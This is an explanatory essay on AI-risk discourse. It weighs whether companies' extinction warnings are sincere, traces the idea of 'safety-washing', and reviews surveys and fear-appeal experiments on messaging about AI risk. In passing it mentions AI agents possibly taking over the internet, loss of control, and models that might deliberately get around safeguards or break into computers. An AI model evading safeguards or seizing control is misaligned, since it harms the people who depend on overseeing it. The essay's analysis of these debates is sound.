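The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) that the industry has decided what the debate is about. He writes that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can comprehend, and that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Both object to journalists who assume that the people who build AI must know best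 whether it will kill everyone.

Ball is right that training models doesn't make someone an expert on how governments, armies and markets would respond to them. It is less clear that the industry imposed the story. Ball himself traces it to earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

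### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics on 15 October 2026 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He describes the same three versions of the charge and calls all of them "clearly false". He argues that AI experts without ties to big companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

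Alexander's main evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He expects the figures would be higher today.

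He also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio took up activism the same year. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, is the one of the three who runs an AI company, worth $3 billion.

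Several people gave up or risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to disparage the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is evidence of honesty because it is harder for a pretender to do than for an honest person. An employee who invented a danger to raise the share price would want to keep the shares. This is evidence only about the people who left, since the executives who stayed have made no such sacrifice.

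The people who left are also not fully independent of those who stayed. Alexander lists Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has no AI company to promote, but in 2017 he and Dario Amodei were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

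The argument that the warnings came before the companies relies largely on Amodei's history. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

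Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to work on the problem. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which might eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. If Hedley remembers this correctly, one of OpenAI's most commercially minded leaders did not think of safety as a selling point in 2017. Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow the industry down also looks much like what he wanted nine years earlier, before he had a company that could profit from it.

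There are good reasons to think that using extinction warnings to win customers or favourable regulation would be foolish. Customers may avoid a product whose maker says it could kill them. Frightened voters may demand a ban instead of the licences that an established company would like, and a ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most. But companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a warning can increase sales even if nobody planned it.

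### What surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the size of the 2024 survey and that its respondents had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Alexander's "over half" is at or slightly above the top of that range. Researchers may have grown more worried in a year, or he may have picked the wording that drew the highest answers.

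The typical researcher in 2023 gave a lower number. The median was 5% or 10% on every version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version Alexander quotes. Their median was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in early January 2024 reduced this to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

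The 72% who want more safety research continue a trend. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. However, the 2021 survey defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", so a researcher who only wanted more reliable software could agree. If the 2024 definition was as broad, the 72% is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

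Worried people might be more willing to answer a survey about AI's future. AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem in 2023 by not revealing the topic in the invitation and by paying respondents, but only 15% of the people it contacted took part. The event study at Harvard shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. The audience's median estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60% before the event began. The question differed slightly from the one researchers answered and was asked more than two years later, but people who attend a discussion of extinction are not a representative sample of the profession.

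A rival survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use, 9% misinformation and 5% hype. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had special access to it.

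The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate, which they report as 7.6% and AI Impacts puts at 4%. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people. The higher figure counts the 7,595 who started the survey, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those emailed.

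The surveys support Alexander's claim that serious concern is common outside the companies. They don't show that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, because he gives no comparable figure for staff. Some later results also suggest wide concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, although a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

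Company leaders do expect superintelligence unusually soon, which is also what a company raising money would most like investors to believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings. But those forecasts now look too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

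### What sincerity leaves open

Alexander's reply works best against people who allege a deliberate strategy, as Sacks did. It is hard to believe that Amodei invented a fear in 2013 to help a company he founded years later. But Seymour and Serazio accept that the warnings may be sincere, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer their criticism.

A sincere belief can be commercially useful even if nobody exploits it. Suppose some researchers conclude from AI's dangers that nobody should build it, and others that careful people should build it first. Investors will fund only the second group. After a few years, the leading companies will employ many people who sincerely believe the danger justifies their work, because people who drew the other conclusion never joined or have left. Their warnings may also change as the money grows. Someone who feared AI in 2013 can choose in 2026 to stress the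 dangers his company claims to handle well, or to favour the rules his rivals would find hardest to follow.

None of this makes the warnings false. But if companies would issue them whether or not AI was dangerous, listeners should ignore them and go by other evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact. A listener's odds that AI is dangerous, after hearing a warning, should be

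new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't).

Suppose a listener starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. If a company would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 5%. If it would be twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%. A warning should lower the estimate only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger. Critics who treat the sales pitch as evidence against the danger need this stronger claim, which a profit motive alone doesn't imply.

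### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

What companies lobby for, what they say in private and what their warnings cost them would all help.

| Explanation | What companies would do if it is true | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Stress danger to investors and customers, but resist laws that would slow sales | Leaders sound more frightened in private than in public |
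| Shutting out rivals | Lobby for licences and fixed costs that small companies can't afford | They support exemptions for small developers |
| Distraction | Bring up extinction when reporters or regulators ask about present harms | They support strict rules on present harms too |
| Sincere fear | Accept restrictions that cost them money, even when rivals gain | They warn in public and lobby to weaken the laws that would bind them |

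A company may have several motives at once, and its staff may not share them. Coxon says executives tone down their fears for the press. This is some evidence against the advertising explanation, because an advertiser would play those fears up, but he is one witness with strong views. An experiment could test the explanation more directly by showing investors the same description of an AI company with and without an extinction warning and asking what they would pay for its shares.

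Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic is harder to interpret, because he also wants governments to require competitors to do the same. A sincere person would ask for this, since a careless rival could cause the disaster, but so would someone who wanted to burden rivals. It would help to know whether he would exempt small developers, and whether Anthropic would keep the evaluators if its competitors refused to have any.

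A sacrifice is a costly signal only if it costs the company more than the resulting publicity is worth. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, it delayed income from its most capable model, but it also got worldwide publicity for the model's power.

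## What safety-washing means and who is accused of it

An AI company can profit from looking careful as well as from looking powerful, and looking careful usually costs less than being careful. Environmentalists had long accused oil companies and hotels of "greenwashing", or making themselves look greener than they were, and people worried about AI adapted the word to "safety-washing".

### Where the term came from

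Adam Scholl proposed the word in July 2022 in *Safetywashing*, a short LessWrong post. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on its upkeep, he wrote, but many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence that the company cares for the environment. Scholl attributed the story to a book hostile to Chevron and warned that it might be misleading, though he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

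Scholl thought the same thing was starting to happen in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because the field was attracting more money and attention. His example was a new company that wanted to train AI to use every API in the world (APIs are interfaces that let one program give commands to another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences, and people often want AI to act in the physical world, which is easier for a system that can use every API. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted he knew only what the company's website said.

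Scholl conceded that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He still suspected that hotels would worry less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter who had worked in AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing "safety-washing" often, mostly on Twitter. That field already used "ethics washing" to mean a show of ethical concern with little substance. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) traces that term to "greenwashing" and, before that, to "whitewashing". Many commentators accused Google of ethics washing in 2019. Google announced an outside council to advise it on issues such as facial recognition, then dissolved the council nine days later after critics objected to some of its members.

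In January 2023 another post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Its author worried that safety-washing leads well-meaning people to work for harmful companies, and that a company which gets credit for looking safe has less reason to become safe. The author proposed several responses:

- use more specific terms, such as "existential safety" when the danger is extinction
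- seek outside reviews, including of one's own work
- create standards like Certified Humane, a label for animal products
- call out safety-washing, and explain why the work on display doesn't address the danger.

The author expected companies to game some of the standards. A commenter who had studied the Fair Trade movement agreed, and said that major companies' involvement seemed to have weakened the movement's standards and increased the number of weak certificates.

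### Opposite complaints about the Bletchley summit

The charge reached governments in November 2023, when Britain hosted world leaders and technology companies at its AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, accused the summit of legitimising the wrong agenda. The piece endorsed the distraction hypothesis and also argued that the methods AI companies call safety have little to do with safety engineering, the discipline that aviation and nuclear power rely on. It said the companies try to build safety into the model, but harm comes from how a model interacts with people and other machines. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, quoted in the piece, called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron because nobody understands such complex software well enough to vouch for its safety.

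AlgoSoc did not think certificates would help. The Peanut Corporation of America had a certification system, but when its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive ordered staff to retest them until they tested negative. Nine people died, and he received a 28-year prison sentence. AlgoSoc said nobody should be surprised if OpenAI retested its models in the same way, but gave no evidence that OpenAI had done so.

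To accuse someone of safety-washing, a critic needs some idea of what real safety work would be, and the critics of the Bletchley summit did not share one. AlgoSoc thought the summit's idea of safety was too narrow, but John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun" (quoted in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*).

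AI companies can also use the accusation against competitors. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) relays a CNBC report in which Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French AI company Mistral, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' negligence. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Mistral a failing grade for safety.

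### Five kinds of safety-washing

The accusations cover at least five kinds of behaviour, and each needs different evidence.

A company may say something false. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general as saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. The states' claims are allegations, and a word as vague as "safe" is hard to prove false. A specific statement, such as that a company ran a certain test before releasing a model, is easier to check.

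A company may also advertise a measure that is real but trivial, like Chevron's preserve. *Beware safety-washing* gives the example of a safety team that a company shows off to the media but grants little power. Legum (2026) made a similar charge about Dario Amodei's September essay in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calling its proposals "relatively toothless" and seeing no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Whether a measure is trivial depends on the size of the danger. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company would be a big step for an ordinary software firm, but it looks small beside Amodei's own warning that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. His request for government regulation is harder to dismiss as a gesture.

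Work that mainly makes AI more capable can be relabelled as safety work, and Scholl suspected the company with the APIs of doing this. He did not name it, but his description fits Adept, a start-up that had launched that April. In *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, which announced his firm's investment in Adept, Motamedi (2022) wrote that the start-up would train its system on "every software tool and API out there". In *ACT-1* (2022), Adept promised to put human feedback at the centre of the company and to judge models by how well they satisfied users. It called the approach a "practical path" to general intelligence rather than the safest one, so Scholl probably meant Adept, but this is not certain.

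Human feedback makes such cases hard to judge. A user's correction that stops a model from filling in the wrong form makes the model do more of what people want, which is one meaning of alignment, but it also makes the model a better product. The relabelling is misleading if the work increases the model's general abilities more than it reduces any danger, and researchers have since looked for this pattern in safety benchmark scores. Adept never fully tested its approach. Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept* reports that the company stopped working on general AI because it required too much fundraising.

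Some safety promises have no means of enforcement. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, citing the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules than the companies want. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the companies both write the standards and grade themselves against them. A company may make a promise sincerely and drop it later when a rival gets ahead, and audits can show whether it kept the promise. A company is safety-washing if it presents a promise as a guarantee while keeping the power to change it.

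In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The documents describe safety as a duty that companies share with users and governments, but rarely make clear who would be held responsible for harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules for AI, arguing that the wrong rules might place blame unfairly or even reduce safety. The study relies on interpretation, and one researcher coded the full set, so another team might have emphasised different things.

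Finally, a company may answer a worry about one meaning of "safety" with evidence about another. For example, someone might ask whether people could lose control of an AI system, and the company might reply that its chatbot rarely says anything hateful. A model that is polite in every conversation could still break into computers when run as an agent. AlgoSoc made a similar charge against OpenAI's "superalignment" team, whose techniques it described as using human feedback to make output more acceptable and reliable. It argued that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. But the companies don't generally treat safety as only a matter of politeness. De and colleagues found that the companies' documents also discuss bioweapons, AI that acts against its designers' intentions, and models that might deliberately get around safeguards. A critic therefore has to show that a company has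 substituted one meaning for another in a particular claim.

### Whether safety-washing has to be deliberate

Scholl's definition can include sincere people, and some later ones don't mention motives. Fearnley and Habli cite a definition from benchmark research that covers both "misrepresenting" and "misinterpreting" gains in capability as gains in safety. *Safety Washing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the term to evaluation methods that systematically overestimate how safe language models are. A laboratory could run the standard tests, report the results honestly and still give a false impression, because the tests poorly predict how the model behaves outside them.

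Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, think safety-washing has happened across the industry. Developers test models by red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but these tests cannot guarantee that no faults remain. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the practices built around the tests made safety claims acceptable even though the tests could not support them.

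People can also mislead themselves. A commenter on Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to train in AI policy at the European Parliament. They later concluded that they had been looking for something that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with little idea of how it would make AI safe. They were horrified that most people they met in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes.

There are good reasons to define safety-washing without reference to intent. Customers who trust an unsafe product are in the same danger whether its maker lied or was mistaken, and outsiders can check a claim against the evidence more easily than they can judge an executive's intent. But if every mistaken claim counted, the term would cover ordinary scientific error, such as a careful experiment that later fails to replicate. A more useful test is whether the claim went beyond the evidence the speaker had,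 or could easily have obtained, at the time. This test covers careless optimism as well as lies. Intent still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, since a sincere speaker may correct an error when someone points it out, while a dishonest one may do so only under threat of a penalty.

### Honest disagreements about the word "safety"

Much of what critics call safety-washing may come from people using the word "safety" differently. Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI has stretched this definition to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and human extinction, and milder harms, such as anxiety or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. They think the technology drove much of the change, because older machines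 could not hold conversations with people.

Governments use the broad meaning too. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and effects on democracy as relevant to safety. A company that reduces bias in its chatbot and calls this safety work is therefore using the word as a regulator might.

One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* thought AI could kill many people through faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, but found the arguments for extinction flimsy. The commenter said that someone who equates safety with preventing extinction could accuse a researcher with this view of safety-washing for truthfully saying that their work makes AI safer. The commenter also distinguished safety-washing from greenwashing, because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the right way to make advanced AI safe. The term might therefore become a "bludgeon" against people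 with a different approach. The post's author agreed that this would be bad, but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming was so clear either.

This defence works best for a company that says which harm it has reduced. Fearnley and Habli recommend the safety case, which nuclear engineers in Britain developed more than sixty years ago. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Whoever writes one has to name the harms it covers, so readers can see that a case about hate speech does not cover loss of control.

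A company may also do valuable safety work and advertise it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this a form of deception, "align-washing", and accuses AI companies of using alignment research to look safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. If the publicity does more harm than the findings do good, that may be a reason not to do the research. But the research can still be useful whatever the company's motive, just as reusing hotel towels saves water whatever the manager's motive.

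### The dispute over a questionnaire

In a comment on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety suggested that researchers who claim a paper reduces existential risk should include an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire that asks them to explain how it does so and to give evidence that they are not just making AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika had introduced the sheets a month earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Accidents in complex systems, they argued, have many indirect causes, such as pressure to cut corners or operators who ignore an alarm because it goes off too often. They thought research that reduces one of these causes may help even if nobody can link it to a specific disaster.

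A commenter replied that the sheets reminded them of the safety forms psychology students fill in before an experiment, which were "mostly a box ticking exercise". Students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The commenter also criticised the example sheet Hendrycks had offered. According to the sheet, a paper on forecasting could help political leaders make better decisions in a world that AI was rapidly changing. The commenter had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. They argued that an author writing at that level of abstraction could find some way almost any AI paper helps. They added that if many researchers had to fill in the sheets, people with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, and safety-washing would increase.

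One of Hendrycks's employees, writing without his review, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit vagueness and social influence more. A written answer can't change with the audience, and critics can attack it. Without the sheet, the forecasters could still have told funders that their paper helped with safety, and the commenter would have had nothing to quote against them. The employee said they would be a bit worried if every conference used the sheets, and preferred requiring them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek funding for it.

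Nobody in the exchange had data on whether the sheets changed what researchers claimed. Accepting indirect benefits strengthens the commenter's objection, because few papers could fail. The employee's reply depends on reviewers reading the answers and rejecting bad ones, which tired reviewers with many papers to review may not do.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, would require the materials that others need to check a safety claim, such as a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are good enough for release. Reproducible test results are harder to produce than a plausible paragraph about indirect benefits. But this requirement only works for claims that someone can test now, which excludes a claim that today's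 research will make extinction less likely in twenty years.

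## What experiments show about frightening messages

For decades, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Most of their experiments test health messages, such as warnings that smoking causes cancer. More recently, researchers and campaigners have tested warnings about AI. Their results bear on the choice of tone and on the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

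### Fear and the belief that something can help

According to the main theories, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems serious, they judge whether they can do anything about it. Psychologists divide this second judgment into response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can take it. The theories predict that people who hold both beliefs will act to reduce the danger, while others will stay afraid and may deal with the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

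A voter who hears that AI could kill everyone might think that a treaty would prevent this (response efficacy) and that signing a petition would help bring about the treaty (self-efficacy). The theories predict that the warning will work well on this voter and badly on one who thinks nobody can stop AI.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested these theories by combining the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

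d = (average of the group that saw the frightening message − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Fear appeals work on average, but the effect is modest. People who saw a frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. At this effect size, a typical person who saw a message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

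Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would help, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages with neither assurance. This supports the prediction that a remedy makes a warning more persuasive, but contradicts the stronger prediction that a warning without a remedy backfires, since 0.21 is still a positive effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

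Frightening messages did backfire in some individual experiments. One experiment in the collection tested frightening messages about bulimia that urged people to seek help. The message had a positive effect when it also said that getting help would be easy (d = 1.40), but backfired when it said that getting help would be hard (d = −0.60). Each figure comes from only 22 people, so neither is precise.

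The collection also includes 21 samples in which researchers compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one. The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The extra fear had no clear benefit or harm, though the interval is wide enough to include either. This result supports neither the view that the most alarming message is the most persuasive nor the view that it repels people.

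Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at the two kinds of assurance. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants and counted only what people did or intended to do, leaving out attitudes. Fear appeals that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention this. Telling people they were capable of acting made no clear difference. If this holds for AI, campaigners should spend less time telling people their voice matters and more time explaining why a treaty or a testing law would work.

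This finding may not hold for AI. About 80% of the messages were about health, where the person who acts also gets the benefit. A smoker who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but nobody can escape extinction by changing their own habits. On environmental and social topics, which resemble AI more closely, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. But that figure comes from 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included attitudes, found no significant difference between topics. Warnings about AI might therefore change people's answers to pollsters more easily than their behavior.

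### How fear and hope change opinions about AI

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, that compared emotional tones. The experiment randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article described only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a control. Since all three articles made the same basic claim about the danger, the experiment comes close to testing the dispute over tone.

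The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary posted under the study nevertheless stated that hope creates greater support for regulation. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more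 likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

Participants who reported more fear supported regulation more, as did those who found the article credible and those who expected regulation to work. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible, and had more faith in regulation, than readers of the frightening one did. The frightening article therefore seems to have gained support by scaring people and lost some by being harder to believe. This explanation agrees with the older research on remedies, but it is less certain than the differences between the groups because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not participants' beliefs. People who already trusted regulators may have liked the hopeful article for that reason.

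If these results hold up, the best tone depends on which policy the message is meant to promote. A frightening article raised support for a pause the most, so that tone would suit MIRI, which wants a halt. It was no better than a hopeful article at raising support for particular rules, which are what Dario Amodei wants.

A single study of this size cannot establish that. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has measured public awareness of the issue, pointed out that Johanna used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could have produced the differences. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes false positives likely. Participants answered after one reading, so the experiment does not show whether the fear lasted.

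*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* examined a much longer message from a blunt speaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

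The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

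Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The experts may have already known the arguments or found Kestin's objections more persuasive, but ten people are too few to tell.

The survey is some evidence against the fear that blunt talk repels listeners, since so few of these listeners moved away from Soares's view. But they had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they may have been more receptive than most people. The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results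 make it look more persuasive than it was. Soares also wrote the study with Kestin, so he helped assess his own talk.

Arguments seem to have less effect on people who haven't sought them out. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a test on about 570 people. Those who read arguments for existential risk without counterarguments raised their estimates by an average of 1.3%. When people also saw counterarguments, more lowered their estimates than raised them. How people entered their answers, such as with a slider or a text box, affected both the estimates and how much they changed. An effect this small could easily disappear in a public debate where opponents respond.

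### The test that ranked extinction last

Opponents of extinction warnings most readily cite a result from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

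The study used a method called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), and each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times best − times worst) ÷ times it appeared.

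Suppose, with invented figures, that a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,000 times and as worst 650 times. Its score would be (1,000 − 650) ÷ 3,500 = 0.10. Scores range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time, to 1, for a message picked as best every time.

Best-worst scaling makes it easier to tell good messages from mediocre ones because people must pick the best and worst from a set. When people rate messages one at a time, many give everything a high rating.

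Of the six themes, jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every group.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say on a theme. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero. A better or worse set of extinction messages could also have changed the average for that theme.

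A more basic problem is that a ranking without a control group cannot show that a message fails. Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero, and some theme has to finish last however persuasive it is. For example, if 40% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 46% after reading about extinction and 50% after reading about jobs, the extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still increase signatures. If the figures were instead 40%, 30% and 35%, the ranking would be the same, but both messages would reduce signatures. To tell these cases apart, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no message and a measure of what people did.

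They conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their data support the weaker claim that Americans in October 2025 found it less compelling than the other themes tested. This finding may still be useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement.

People may also misjudge what would move them. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In a March 2024 experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports Menon's conclusion that Americans'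 beliefs about automation "are stubborn". Even a date two years away did not change most people's views on when automation would affect them or what the government should do. The experiment shows that a popular theme does not guarantee a persuasive message, but it mainly tested how near the threat was, so a different message about jobs might work better.

Trippenbach and colleagues also support their view with data on Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025 when the press reported on a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. They admit that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political action.

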